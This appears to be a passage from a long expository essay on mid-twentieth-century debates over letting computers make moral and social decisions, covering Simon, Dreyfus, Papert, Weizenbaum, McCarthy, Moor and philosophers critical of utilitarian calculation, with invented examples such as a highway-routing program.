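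A highway commissioner who sees only the scores of 90, 103 and 130 has what Johnson and Kobler called a neat solution. He could not tell from them that the order depends on a figure that nobody entered. The omission is most likely innocent, because engineers can count traffic and estimate construction costs but have no standard table for the loss of one's neighbours.

The corrected program is still open to two objections. A resident might say that no number of minutes saved by drivers can make up for 300 broken-up households, which denies that the two goods are commensurable. The list may also still be too short, since the railway route might cut a school off from most of its pupils. A planner who walked the route might notice this. A planner who worked from cost tables with a pencil might miss it just as the computer did, so the case for human processing depends on what the human looks at.

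### Replies in *Fortune*

Burck presented both papers fairly before answering them. He called Johnson and Kobler's warnings one-sided and based on supposition rather than experience, and said they assumed people would take the worst possible course. Some computer specialists complained that the two writers must think computer owners were vastly stupid or bent on destroying themselves. Burck still conceded that the warnings had a valid point and that only fools would not stop to consider them.

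Burck's best argument was that programming improves how people think about their problems. They have to state a problem far more thoroughly than they otherwise would, so they can hardly be unaware of what the program leaves out. The highway example partly supports him. Once the formula has a column for homes, the council must settle on a figure for each one, and residents can dispute that figure in public more easily than a planner's hunch. But writing a formula exposes only the factors that somebody thought to include. Johnson and Kobler claimed that even people who know a machine's limits come to forget them, while Burck claimed that programmers can hardly overlook them, and neither side offered measurements.

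Burck also relied on competition. Most computers belonged to businesses, he argued, and a company that surrendered its judgement to a machine would lose out to smarter rivals. This is a reasonable argument about errors that cost the company money. But competition gives little protection to people outside the company who are harmed by its decisions, and none against a highway department, which has no competitors. Burck added that the existence of the warnings suggested people would heed them, and that military experts were already studying the problems caused by the machines' speed.

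Another reply to Neisser was that nobody would want to copy human thinking in all its complexity. One research worker told Burck that programmers could certainly make a computer behave "just as foolishly as any human being". On this view, single-mindedness is a merit because the machine thinks accurately and without irrelevant emotions or immoral drives. For example, a program will not favour the railway because the commissioner's brother owns land beside it. This is a good reply when the criteria are right, since a second motive would then only distract or corrupt the decision. It does not help with the decisions that worried Neisser, where nobody has managed to state all the criteria and a decision maker's other concerns may bring a missing one to mind.

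Near the start of his article, Burck also wrote that if computers ever bettered human brainpower "broadly defined", the fear of people handing over moral and social decisions to them would become academic, since the computers' judgements would be better too. This is true by definition if brainpower includes caring about the right things, but it does not follow if brainpower means only skill in reasoning. For example, a faster and more ingenious version of the highway program could examine a thousand routes instead of three and would still put no value on the homes.

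### Simon's processor with many goals

Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, gave the most careful answer. With Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw he had written a program that proved theorems in logic, and he treated such programs as theories of how people think. He agreed with Neisser that development played a small part in the programs of the day and emotion almost none, and that most of them seemed to follow a single top-level goal. He tried to show that a theory of the same type could include emotion and many motives, and he left development to another paper.

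He began with a processor that does only a few things at a time, as he believed the human brain does, and that works through a hierarchy of goals. A program for walking to the 1400 block of a street consists of walking a block, crossing an intersection, and repeating both until the walker reaches the 1400 block. Walking a block consists of steps with the left foot and the right. Every action serves the goal at the top, which is why such programs look single-minded.

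Several goals can nevertheless share the processor if each of them comes to an end. Simon listed four ways a goal can end. The program may achieve it outright, run out of time, stop after a set of methods has failed, or satisfice, which was Simon's term for stopping when a result is good enough. A satisficing program stops when it finds, for example, a plan that will make at least a certain profit or a chess move that will win at least a pawn. A program that searched for the best possible move might go on indefinitely and never reach its next goal.

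Goals can then wait in a queue or take turns in a fixed cycle. A queue works only if the goals together need a small fraction of the available time and each joins the queue well before it becomes urgent. Hunger, for example, has to start long enough before starvation to leave time to find food.

Simon's second device was to give a single goal many criteria. In his example, a hungry gentleman dresses for dinner and eats legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork. Simon saw no need to call one requirement the goal and the rest side conditions, since one could equally say that the man's goal is to dine in his dinner jacket. He added that chess programs already evaluated the safety of their pieces, their control of the centre and their opponent's mobility, and could also use aesthetic criteria. The chess example is weaker, because safe pieces and control of the centre are means to winning.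 Wearing a dinner jacket does nothing to relieve hunger, so the wish to wear one is a second motive of the kind Neisser meant.

A queue is too slow for emergencies, so Simon added an interrupt. Part of the system watches for urgent needs while the main program runs, and when it detects one, it sets the current goal aside and starts another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that thirst rises by 5 points an hour and hunger by 2, and that either can interrupt at 20. Thirst will interrupt after four hours and hunger after ten, which suits a body that stores less water than food. Loud noises, sudden movements and anxious memories can also interrupt. Simon identified this mechanism with much of what people call emotional behaviour. It also explains why emotion fades with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled rider rarely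 needs to because keeping his balance has become part of the task.

### How far Simon's design answers Neisser

Simon concluded that theories of this type could "readily" acquire the emotions and multiple motives that Neisser found missing. Neisser had used the same word to say the opposite about problem-solving programs. Simon was right about the mechanism, because a computer that does one thing at a time can still pursue many goals.

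Suppose that instead of computing a single score, the highway program accepts the first route that costs no more than $50 million, takes no more than 12 minutes and destroys no more than 50 homes. It rejects the road through the old town because that route would destroy too many homes, and it accepts the railway route, without needing a price per household. It would reject any route that destroyed more than 50 homes, however much money or time the route saved. Unlike the single score, satisficing on several counts therefore does not assume commensurability.

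But the program can have a limit on homes only if somebody thinks of them. If nobody does, the road through the old town passes the two remaining tests, and the program stops without examining the other two routes. The commissioner then never learns that the railway was an alternative, whereas the scoring program would at least have listed it.

An interrupt has the same weakness. A petition from the residents would interrupt a human planner because years of living among people have taught him what an angry crowd means. Simon wrote that as people mature, they learn an increasingly sophisticated set of signs that another person's response calls for attention. In his design, too, new stimuli can become interrupts through learning. But a machine would need something like the planner's history to learn what a petition means, and development is the one of Neisser's three characteristics that Simon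 postponed. Simon also noted that his theory probably does not cover intense aesthetic emotion, such as people feel when listening to music. A program could treat the ugliness of Johnson and Kobler's highway as another criterion if someone could define ugliness for it.

Simon conceded the point that matters most for social and government decisions: existing programs look single-minded largely because programmers have "excessively simplified or abstracted" the content of the criteria for choice. Like Samuel, he traced the fault to what people had put into the machine. His paper concerned human psychology, and he did not claim that anyone could write adequate criteria for routing a highway or waging a war. He had shown where a person's many motives could go in a program, but the programmer still had to find out what they were.

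## Dreyfus and Weizenbaum: judgement is more than calculation

Simon's answer to Neisser left programmers to find out what people care about and write it down. Two critics of the 1970s thought this would not be enough. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT and later at Berkeley, argued that nobody can write down what people care about in the form a digital computer needs, and that such a machine therefore cannot exercise judgement. Joseph Weizenbaum objected on moral grounds. He accepted that a machine might sometimes reach the correct decision in a courtroom or a clinic, but argued that people still ought not to let it decide.

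Engineers could refute Dreyfus by building a machine that plainly judged well. Weizenbaum could accept that machine's record and still object, because his objection is about what people owe each other.

### Dreyfus on what makes a fact relevant

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, began from a practical problem in artificial intelligence. Researchers were trying to give machines knowledge of the world by storing large numbers of separate facts, but their programs slowed to a halt as the facts accumulated. People don't seem to have this problem. A woman who comes home to a flooded kitchen looks for the tap that shuts off the water, without first considering and dismissing the colour of the curtains or the day of the week.

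Dreyfus explained the difference by what people are doing and why. Their tasks already organize the things they encounter, and those tasks serve goals that meet bodily and social needs. He compared the everyday world to a chessboard as a master sees it, with areas that attract and areas that repel, and wrote that everyone is a master player in everyday life.

Dreyfus then considered an obvious proposal. If goals determine which facts are relevant, a programmer could store a list of a person's objectives and their priorities alongside the facts. Dreyfus called this list a utility function, the term used by people who wrote decision-making programs, and it amounts to an objective function. He objected that explicit objectives had not been enough even for neat logical puzzles, because before a theorem-proving program could start, its programmers had quietly decided which logical operations mattered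 most.

Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, had come close to Dreyfus's point when he wrote that "a man has values while a machine has objectives". Watanabe granted that a machine can easily copy utilitarian behaviour if someone gives it the usefulness and probability of every outcome. But he thought it could never reach the source from which people derive that usefulness. He also claimed to have proved that any two objects have the same number of properties in common.

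A small example, invented for this report, makes that surprising claim plausible. Take a plum, a cherry and a lawnmower, and count as a property anything that picks out some group of them. The plum and the cherry share two properties, because they appear together in two groups: the pair and the full set of three. The plum and the lawnmower also share two, for the same reason. Only a contrived description, such as "purple or heavier than ten kilos", picks out just the plum and the lawnmower, but it is still logically valid as a property. People find the plum more like the cherry because they treat some properties, such as being edible, as more important than others. Watanabe traced these judgements of importance to human values.

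Dreyfus agreed that machines lacked something here, but he thought Watanabe had failed to show what it was. Watanabe did not explain why a value is not just a vague objective, which a programmer could represent as a range on a scale. Dreyfus blamed the word "value". It makes importance sound like one more property of a thing, like its colour or hardness, which anyone can add, take away or put on a list.

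In Dreyfus's view, how much something matters depends on the situation in which people come across it. Suppose a programmer rates "water on the floor" nine out of ten for urgency. The rating is right for a kitchen but wrong for a swimming pool's changing room, so the programmer adds an exception. But a plumber may need to know about water there, and so may a lawyer whose client has slipped on it. Each exception is another fact, and the machine still needs a way to determine when that fact matters. A woman in her own kitchen doesn't need the list, because her concern for her home has already picked out what matters.

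Dreyfus noted two further differences between a person's concerns and a machine's table of objectives. The table has to be specific from the start, while people make their concerns only as specific as the situation demands. A machine also has to check its progress against the table at set intervals, while a person's interest in a goal guides what they notice all along. He was therefore unimpressed by Simon's proposal to give programs emotions through interrupts. He thought that emotions and concerns accompany thinking and steer it the whole time, rather than interrupting it from outside.

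### Needs that nobody can list in advance

Dreyfus also denied that human needs are fixed, so even a very long list might not capture them. Drawing on the philosopher Samuel Todes, he argued that someone who feels a need does not at first know what it is for. They search until something satisfies them, and it only then seems to be what they wanted all along. His example was a man who falls in love. The man did not need this particular woman before he met her, but now he does, and he sees his earlier life as having lacked her.

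Dreyfus thought that whole societies change in a similar way. Christianity, for example, made possible a new kind of love and made heroism suspect as a sign of pride. He used Thomas Kuhn's history of science to argue that even facts shift when scientists adopt a new framework. A machine that works from a fixed store of facts and goals would miss such changes, and no programmer could enter them beforehand.

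This is a stronger claim than Wiener's. Wiener's factory owner knew, or could have worked out, that he did not want a huge stock of unsold bottles. Dreyfus described people who could not have stated their purpose even with careful thought, because part of it did not yet exist. A couple may ask an estate agent's program for three bedrooms and a garden, then visit a small flat above a harbour and discover that they want to live by the sea. The program followed their instructions correctly, but they gave those instructions before they had seen the harbour.

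Dreyfus did not believe that the mind lies outside nature, and in the book he saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its parts were sufficiently like a human being's. But he concluded that a digital computer cannot simulate indeterminate needs, because its whole existence is a series of determinate states. He worried less about clever machines than about people who come to see themselves as machines, and he called the real risk "subintelligent human beings".

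### Papert's reply

Dreyfus attacked artificial intelligence in papers of 1965 and 1967, and Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied four years before Dreyfus's book came out. In an angry draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused him of getting nearly all his facts wrong. Papert said he objected to Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions, which his maiden Aunt Agatha shared on the honest ground that machines do not love or make jokes.

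According to Papert, Dreyfus's most serious mistake was to infer from the failure of one method that a problem has no solution. Dreyfus wrote as though a computer looking for an item in a long list had to read every item in turn. A program looking for a name among a million in no particular order may read half a million of them on average. But if the names are in alphabetical order, it can open the list in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes at most 20 looks.

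Papert also objected to settling questions about machines by introspection. Dreyfus had asked how a determinate process could give rise to an experience of indeterminacy. Papert replied that one could equally ask how small events in the nerves give rise to an experience of largeness or blueness, and reject neurology on the same grounds. When he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina. Likewise, people who choose a chess move by intuition learn little about how their brains found it, and even less about how a machine must find one.

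Papert also complained that Dreyfus asked whether computers can play chess, when the useful question is how well a machine of a given size plays. He wrote that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the first decade, taking account of no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Papert also reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

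Moor supported Papert on the general point in 1979, though he was kinder to Dreyfus. He agreed that people grasp a situation as a whole, and gave as an example the sentence "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had". Readers see the pun at once, without feeling that they have analysed it, and the computers of 1979 were very poor at this. But behaviour that looks lawless at one level may follow strict laws at another. Unconscious processes may turn out to be computable, in which case a machine could one day carry them out.

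These replies refute the argument from determinate states. They also show that Dreyfus had not proved the relevance problem insoluble, though neither Papert nor Moor solved it. The chess defeat helps Papert less than he thought, because chess players already know what counts as winning. In the harbour flat example, the difficulty comes from how people find out what they want, and it would remain even if the estate agent's program understood every word of the request. Dreyfus was therefore making a claim about people as well as one about machines, and better machines could refute only the claim about machines.

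### Weizenbaum's psychiatrist and judge

Weizenbaum came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that held typed conversations by searching the user's sentences for keywords and turning them into replies. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. If a user typed that everybody laughed at him, the word "everybody" could produce the question "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world, which suited a program with no knowledge of it. According to *The Limits of Computation*, a study of ELIZA and its successors, he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program.

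Weizenbaum set out his conclusions in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises the book's central distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computational activity that people can ultimately program, while choosing comes from judgement, which can take in non-mathematical things such as emotions.

A hypothetical judge has to sentence two burglars with the same record for the same offence. A program that looked up the sentence in a table would be deciding. The judge would be choosing if she noticed that one man was ashamed and the other was boasting, and knew from her own life what shame is. This distinction between deciding and choosing is partly a matter of vocabulary. Moor counted weighing the options as part of deciding, so it does not follow from the words alone that a machine should not weigh them.

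Weizenbaum objected to the basis on which computers make decisions. He granted that they can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, in the sense that they can flip coins in very sophisticated ways. They might even reach correct decisions in some cases, he wrote, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that people cannot tell a computer.

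In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, so his objection was not that machines are too stupid to judge. He concluded that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to human intelligence in a certain range of human affairs, because a computer acquires its knowledge through a different experience of the world. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) had already argued that readers understand a text partly through what they bring to it themselves. On this view, a machine would read a widow's statement to the court without any grief of its own to help it understand.

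### From an alien life to a moral limit

It does not follow immediately that a machine ought not to decide. A vet has not lived a dog's life and still makes good decisions about dogs. The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan tried to supply the missing steps. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, set out the book's main theme as an informal argument:

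1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience nobody can describe in a language.
3. It is therefore wrong to have computers perform tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan found the first premise much harder to apply than Weizenbaum supposed. Elections, for example, rightly treat voters as anonymous. The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that anyone who decides about a person without fully understanding them treats them as less than whole. Human judges rarely understand a defendant fully, so they would be doing this too, unless a partial understanding drawn from a shared kind of life is enough.

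In his dispute with McCarthy, Weizenbaum gave a reason that applies better to the psychiatrist than to the judge. He wrote that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms the patient and perhaps the surgeon. He feared that people who took their troubles to a machine would come to see themselves as objects, and that this view of human beings would do too much damage to human culture. He accepted that surgeons need some distance from a patient to cut into him, so long as the surgeon still sees a whole person and the patient never has to see himself as a thing.

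This is partly a prediction about how patients would feel, and evidence could count against it. If people left a machine's consulting room with more respect for themselves than before, Weizenbaum would have to show that they had been harmed in a way they could not see. The prediction also doesn't fit easily with his own experience, since ELIZA's users confided in the program as if it were a person. The two dangers may be connected, because a person who mistakes a keyword search for sympathy may end up with a poorer idea of what sympathy is, though Weizenbaum had no measurements of this.

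Weizenbaum had also argued in 1972 that when a machine gives a verdict, no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", and so nobody has a basis on which to challenge it. A defendant can appeal against a judge's reasons, but has nothing to appeal against if the court can only point to an output. This complaint holds even if the output is correct, and it does not depend on whether the machine has suffered. But it weakens if the machine can give its reasons and an official has to answer for them.

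### Instrumental reason

Weizenbaum called one of his chapters "Against the imperialism of instrumental reason". Instrumental reason looks for the best means to an end without examining the end. Everyone needs it, but Weizenbaum objected to treating it as the whole of reason. In one example from the book, as recorded in University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They thought moral opposition was not enough, so they proposed an alternative that would do the same job, the widespread use of landmines.

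Weizenbaum borrowed much of this from critics of technology and politics who were not writing about computers in particular. McCarthy named Lewis Mumford, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul as the sources. Weizenbaum, whose book was subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*, also quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the American officials who ran the Vietnam war prided themselves on being rational and "did not judge; they calculated".

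Weizenbaum blamed a habit of science for the change. In an essay published before the book, he discussed Simon's remark that an ant, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple, and that its complicated path mostly reflects the complicated ground it walks over (Weizenbaum, 1975). Simon set aside the ant's chemistry, which he knew to be complex, to study its behaviour. Weizenbaum accepted this kind of simplification but objected when scientists then treated the simplified picture as a complete account, and he feared the same would happen with people.

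Weizenbaum criticises policymakers for being utilitarian in the loose sense, and he does not attack the moral theory. A follower of Bentham could condemn the landmine plan by counting the farmers who would step on the mines for years afterwards. Weizenbaum objects that, before any such counting, the scientists had stopped asking whether the job should be done at all, which did not require a computer. He discusses computers because they make calculation easy and impressive, and because he thought they reinforced existing pressures on people to see themselves as more mechanical.

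### McCarthy and Buchanan reply

John McCarthy of Stanford, who had named artificial intelligence, reviewed Weizenbaum's book in "An Unreasonable Book". In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, so that no definite view could be attributed to him. He thought that Weizenbaum's views, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology, since both treat a living thing as a set of interacting parts. He also took the book to claim that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people, which Weizenbaum denied.

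After dealing with these misunderstandings, the two men still disagreed about whether a different experience must produce an alien mind. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, argued that it need not, since people who are both deaf and blind can develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that much ordinary experience is unnecessary for developing such views. But a deaf and blind child still gets hungry, depends on a parent and knows what it is to be held. Dreyfus would say that these needs are what allow the child to develop a similar view of the world, and that a machine has none of them.

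McCarthy also refused to blame reason for bad policies. If a computer gave wrong answers because it was fed wrong assumptions, he wanted to criticise the assumptions. Samuel had said much the same about Wiener's fears. This reply works well for a faulty forecast but less well for the landmine plan, because the mines might have worked exactly as the scientists assumed. McCarthy could answer that the plan left out a premise about the worth of the people living there, but somebody would have to notice the omission, and Weizenbaum complained that clever people had stopped looking for such things.

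McCarthy thought work on a computer psychiatrist was premature until scientists understood mental processes better, and there was no existing program he would support. But he asked Weizenbaum whether it would be immoral to try to write a program that gave psychiatric treatment if its makers took the precautions customary in medicine for testing whether a treatment works and what side effects it has. If good test results would satisfy Weizenbaum, his objection concerns the safety of a treatment; otherwise, he needs to explain what harm the tests would miss. He had pointed to damage to the patient's self-image and to the culture. A trial could test for damage to self-image, but hardly for damage to the culture.

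McCarthy also had a practical objection to the word "obscenity". When a prominent scientist calls a line of research obscene, other people start to ask how to prevent it, and McCarthy thought the movement to assess new technology was already trying to gain a power of approval over science. He asked for a definition so that a poor graduate student could be sure of not being guilty, but Weizenbaum did not give him one in this exchange.

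Buchanan put the same worry more gently. Weizenbaum had asked why the duty to protect life from being treated as an object should need explaining. Buchanan replied that legislators and the public cannot make informed decisions if scientists give no reasons for theirs. He also did not find Weizenbaum's appeal to each person's inner voice reassuring, because nobody knows what another person's conscience will tell him. In a note that September, Weizenbaum (1976) called Buchanan's review so deep that he would answer it only after considerable thought, and feared he would not find the time.

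Buchanan also drew from the book a test for a competent manager, who must understand the basis of a program's decisions and remain able and willing to override them. He added that a program becomes less dangerous in anyone's hands if it can show its reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. This would meet much of Weizenbaum's complaint about responsibility, because a person could accept or reject the program's reasoning and take responsibility for that choice. Buchanan was helping to build such a program, which Moor chose as his main example.

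### Moor: find out how well the machine decides

Moor thought that both the critics and the enthusiasts had claimed to know too much. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that computers would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in the "visible future". Dreyfus had declared further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor held that a computer's ability at any given intellectual task is an empirical matter, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would match human beings.

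The evidence needed to assess someone's judgement depends on how clear the standards for the decision are. Where they are clear, a track record is enough. If a gambler regularly picks winning horses, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how, and if he keeps losing, his explanations do little to show good judgement. Where the standards are fuzzy, observers have to rely more on the decision maker's reasons. It may be impossible to count how many "correct" grades a professor has awarded, but a colleague can read her reasons for each one.

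Moor cited MYCIN as evidence that a machine could pass the harder test. The program advised doctors on which drugs to give hospital patients with bacterial infections. Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, and not every doctor is a specialist. MYCIN prompted them for test results, the site of the infection, the patient's allergies and the state of the kidneys and liver. It then applied more than 200 rules, each giving a conclusion to draw if certain conditions were met. When a doctor asked why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached its advice, the program could show the steps. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended treatments acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

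The 75 per cent figure is not a measure of MYCIN's accuracy, because experts disagreed about the correct treatment in some cases. Moor did not report how often they would have accepted one another's advice. A rate of 75 per cent would be impressive if specialists endorsed each other's choices 80 per cent of the time, but alarming if they did so 99 per cent of the time. MYCIN's explanations support Moor's argument better, because a doctor who had never seen the program's record could still use them to check its reasoning in the case in front of her.

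Moor applied this to Weizenbaum's remark about bases that no one should accept. If Weizenbaum meant the machine's inner workings, these may differ from a person's without being worse. If he meant the machine's justifications, he had not shown that they must always be bad. A computer might one day support a ruling with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Moor accepted that this might never happen, but he did not think it impossible. He thought Weizenbaum had confused an outsider's lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may treat a remote community better than anyone born there, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at choosing antibiotics.

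MYCIN is only a partial answer to Weizenbaum. Doctors and patients agreed on what the program was for, even where they disagreed about the drugs. In a criminal court, people disagree about whether a sentence should punish, deter or reform, so one expert may object on principle to a justification that satisfies another. The argument from competence also does not address Weizenbaum's worry about responsibility, though Moor answered it elsewhere in the paper.

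### The limit Moor accepted

Showing that a computer can make a decision competently does not settle whether people should let it. Moor considered three rules that might limit delegation and rejected them all as general rules. He rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions people want to make because, if a machine diagnosed disease far better than doctors and saved many lives, the doctors' pleasure in diagnosing would not outweigh the deaths caused by leaving the task to them. He also rejected a ban on computers making decisions that people make more competently, since it may be worth accepting slightly less competent decisions to spare people dangerous or stupefying work.

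Moor thought the most reasonable of the three rules was that people must always be able to override the machine, but he rejected it too. If computer-driven cars greatly reduced deaths, and accidents soared whenever passengers took the controls, he argued, there would be a strong moral case for removing the override. Wiener had said he would hate to ride in an automatic car without a handle to take over. His handle protects against a machine with the wrong aim or an unrecognised fault, while Moor imagined a machine already shown to be safer, so they were answering different questions.

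Moor did think there was one kind of decision computers should never make, which was what people's basic goals and values are and which of them come first. His examples of basic values included human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. People judge all other decisions by their basic goals and values, and by definition have no further standard for judging those. Moor argued that since people want computers to work for human ends, they should not let a computer change those ends, for example by promoting the welfare of computers at the expense of human welfare.

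Moor also thought that computers cannot be legally or morally responsible for their decisions, at least if they are not persons. Lawmakers have since reserved some decisions to people, whereas Moor proposed a continuing duty to ask how the machine has been shown to be competent and why, given people's goals, it is better to use it than a person. He feared that economic pressure would stop people asking. His example was a company whose spokesman announces that the computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when it has only picked out the employees with the least seniority.

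Moor believed that his limit would restrict computers very little, because people rarely decide to change their basic goals. The goals themselves are fairly constant, but their order of priority is much less so. Suppose one drug cures 90 patients in a hundred and damages the kidneys of five, while another cures 80 and damages none. No medical fact determines whether ten more cures are worth five damaged pairs of kidneys. If MYCIN's experts wrote a rule that prefers the first drug, they set the priority themselves. A machine that works out its own weighting from past cases also sets a priority, possibly without anyone noticing, even though Moor reserved such decisions for people.

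Dreyfus's account of needs makes this line even harder to maintain, because he thinks people often learn which goal matters more to them only when they have to choose. A patient who was sure she wanted the best chance of a cure may change her mind when she hears about the kidneys. Applied strictly, Moor's limit would therefore keep a person involved in every decision where basic goals conflict, unless people had already agreed how much of one goal they would give up for the other.

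## Philosophers against the utilitarian sum

A limit like Moor's leaves people to agree on how much of one basic goal they would give up for another. During the 1970s, several moral philosophers and a lawyer objected to such agreements. They argued that some goods have no rate of exchange, or that people damage them by acting as if they had one. If they were right, adding up such goods is a mistake whether a computer, an official or a private person does it.

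The philosophers' main target was utilitarianism as a moral theory, which relies on commensurability in two ways. It puts different goods, such as health, friendship and a quiet street, on one scale within each person's life, then adds up different people's totals. Critics called the first step "reduction", which *Human Welfare*, in the London Review of Books, explains as "regarding all interests, ideals, aspirations and desires as on the same level". Adding the missing items to a machine's list would have answered Wiener's complaint about the bottle factory, but it does not answer the objection to reduction.

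### Hampshire: acts that are out of the question

The Oxford philosopher Stuart Hampshire criticized utilitarianism in "Morality and Pessimism", a lecture he gave at Cambridge in 1972, during the Vietnam war. He granted that it had done much good when reformers used it against cruel laws, but argued that it had also taught people to treat every act as open to calculation. Most moralities forbid some acts outright, especially in matters of killing, sexual and family life, and the administration of justice. Hampshire thought that these prohibitions support one another as parts of a way of life, and that people can reasonably keep them without deriving them from a single principle. To a utilitarian, each is at best a rule of thumb that a large enough benefit would override.

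Hampshire thought the damage was visible in politics, where governments had justified wars and massacres by their long-term benefits and academic advisers kept supplying the calculations. His concern was that the calculation had made the killing thinkable, and that the victims were dead before anyone could check the forecast. That concern remains even though a utilitarian can reply that a war whose benefits never arrive fails on utilitarian grounds too. Hampshire called this kind of thinking mechanical, but he was describing politicians and professors. Weizenbaum drew a similar contrast between judgement and calculation, but he was writing about computers, which play no part in Hampshire's argument.

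Hampshire complained that utilitarians equate being rational with calculating constantly. A reviewer in The Spectator (1980) answered that the theory requires only that people could calculate in principle and that they do so from time to time. A family can live within its budget without pricing every meal. This is a fair reply to the word "constantly", but Hampshire's objection still holds, because a ban on torture that officials reconsider once a year by recalculating its effects is a different sort of rule from one that they never reconsider.

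The weak point in Hampshire's position is that ways of life have included many prohibitions that few people now defend, such as bans on marriage between castes or races. Reformers often got rid of these by asking whom they helped and whom they hurt. A speaker in the Gifford Lectures, a Scottish series on religion and philosophy, saw in Hampshire some nostalgia for older conceptions of morality. Hampshire needs a way to tell prohibitions worth keeping from mere taboos, and the obvious way is to count the harm they do.

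His argument that moral conflict is real was stronger. A review of his essays in The New York Review of Books explained that he attacked the idea that every situation offers a choice that leaves nothing to regret. When Samuel's checkers program gave up three men for two kings, the kings fully made up for the loss. But a woman who breaks a promise to sit with a dying friend because she has to drive an injured stranger to hospital may choose correctly and still owe her friend something, which a single total cannot represent.

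### Williams: whose decision is it?

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams 1973), J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism and Bernard Williams, then at Cambridge, argued against it using two invented cases. In the first, George, a chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. In the second, Jim, a botanist on an expedition in South America, arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people. The captain offers him a favour as a guest: if Jim shoots one of the twenty, the others will go free.

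Under utilitarianism, George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought this was probably right in Jim's case, but he objected to the reasoning behind it. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) divides his objection into two parts. The first concerns negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent, including what others do, as for what they do themselves. The second concerns integrity. A person's deepest commitments make up much of who he is, and utilitarianism requires him to drop them whenever doing so would increase total utility.

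In George's case, a utilitarian can count the distress the job will cause him and weigh it against his family's need for money and the harm his rival might do. But George is distressed because he believes the work is wrong. Counting his distress as an unpleasant feeling, like a toothache, leaves out the belief that explains it. If George's feelings were merely unpleasant, the sensible advice would be to get over them. Neither case involves a machine, and Williams drew no lesson about computers from them.

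### Hare's two levels

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare gave the fullest utilitarian reply, in papers of the 1970s and in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles learned when young, such as keeping promises and not killing, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they choose which principles to teach, and settle conflicts between them, by asking what would best satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias who could think critically all the time. Humans lack time and information and are prone to special pleading, so he argued that they do more good overall by sticking to their principles in almost every case.

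Suppose a doctor thinks a lie would spare a patient some pain. If she lies whenever her own estimate favours it, she will sometimes misjudge, and patients will stop believing doctors. A utilitarian would therefore want her to be so averse to lying that she feels the aversion even when a lie would do good. On this account, a good upbringing should produce Jim's horror at shooting a man. His horror does not show that utilitarianism is false, because cases like his are too rare for anyone to train people for them.

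Hare took Williams to be saying that utilitarianism gives Jim and George the wrong advice. Williams denied that this was his point, and he also objected to Hare's two levels of moral thinking. In his view, a mother who regards her loyalty to her children as a device for raising total welfare no longer sees it as she did, and she cannot keep the two views separate. Hare could answer that people often manage something like this, as when a judge follows a statute in court and argues in the evening for its repeal. That comparison works for rules that people adopt for a purpose, but it is less convincing for love, which few parents would describe that way.

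Hare also kept the utilitarian sum, but he used it to choose principles rather than to make daily decisions. Legislatures and health commissions largely make that kind of choice. The political philosopher Jonathan Wolff, by contrast, later defended utilitarianism and cost-benefit analysis as decision procedures rather than as moral theories. He compared them to a powerful but destructive technology that people may use once they know under what conditions it is safe.

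### Tribe and MacIntyre on the analysts

In "Policy Science: Analysis or Ideology?" (1972), the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe argued that the techniques of policy science, such as cost-benefit analysis, favour some ends over others, although their users presented them as neutral. The techniques score outcomes and neglect the process that led to them. If two councils chose the same bus route, one after hearing from residents and the other in secret, an analyst scoring the routes would rate the two decisions equally. The techniques also break a value such as bodily integrity into separate interests that an analyst can trade, although people hold such a value partly to keep it out of trade. Tribe's argument concerns the method, whether or not the analyst uses a computer.

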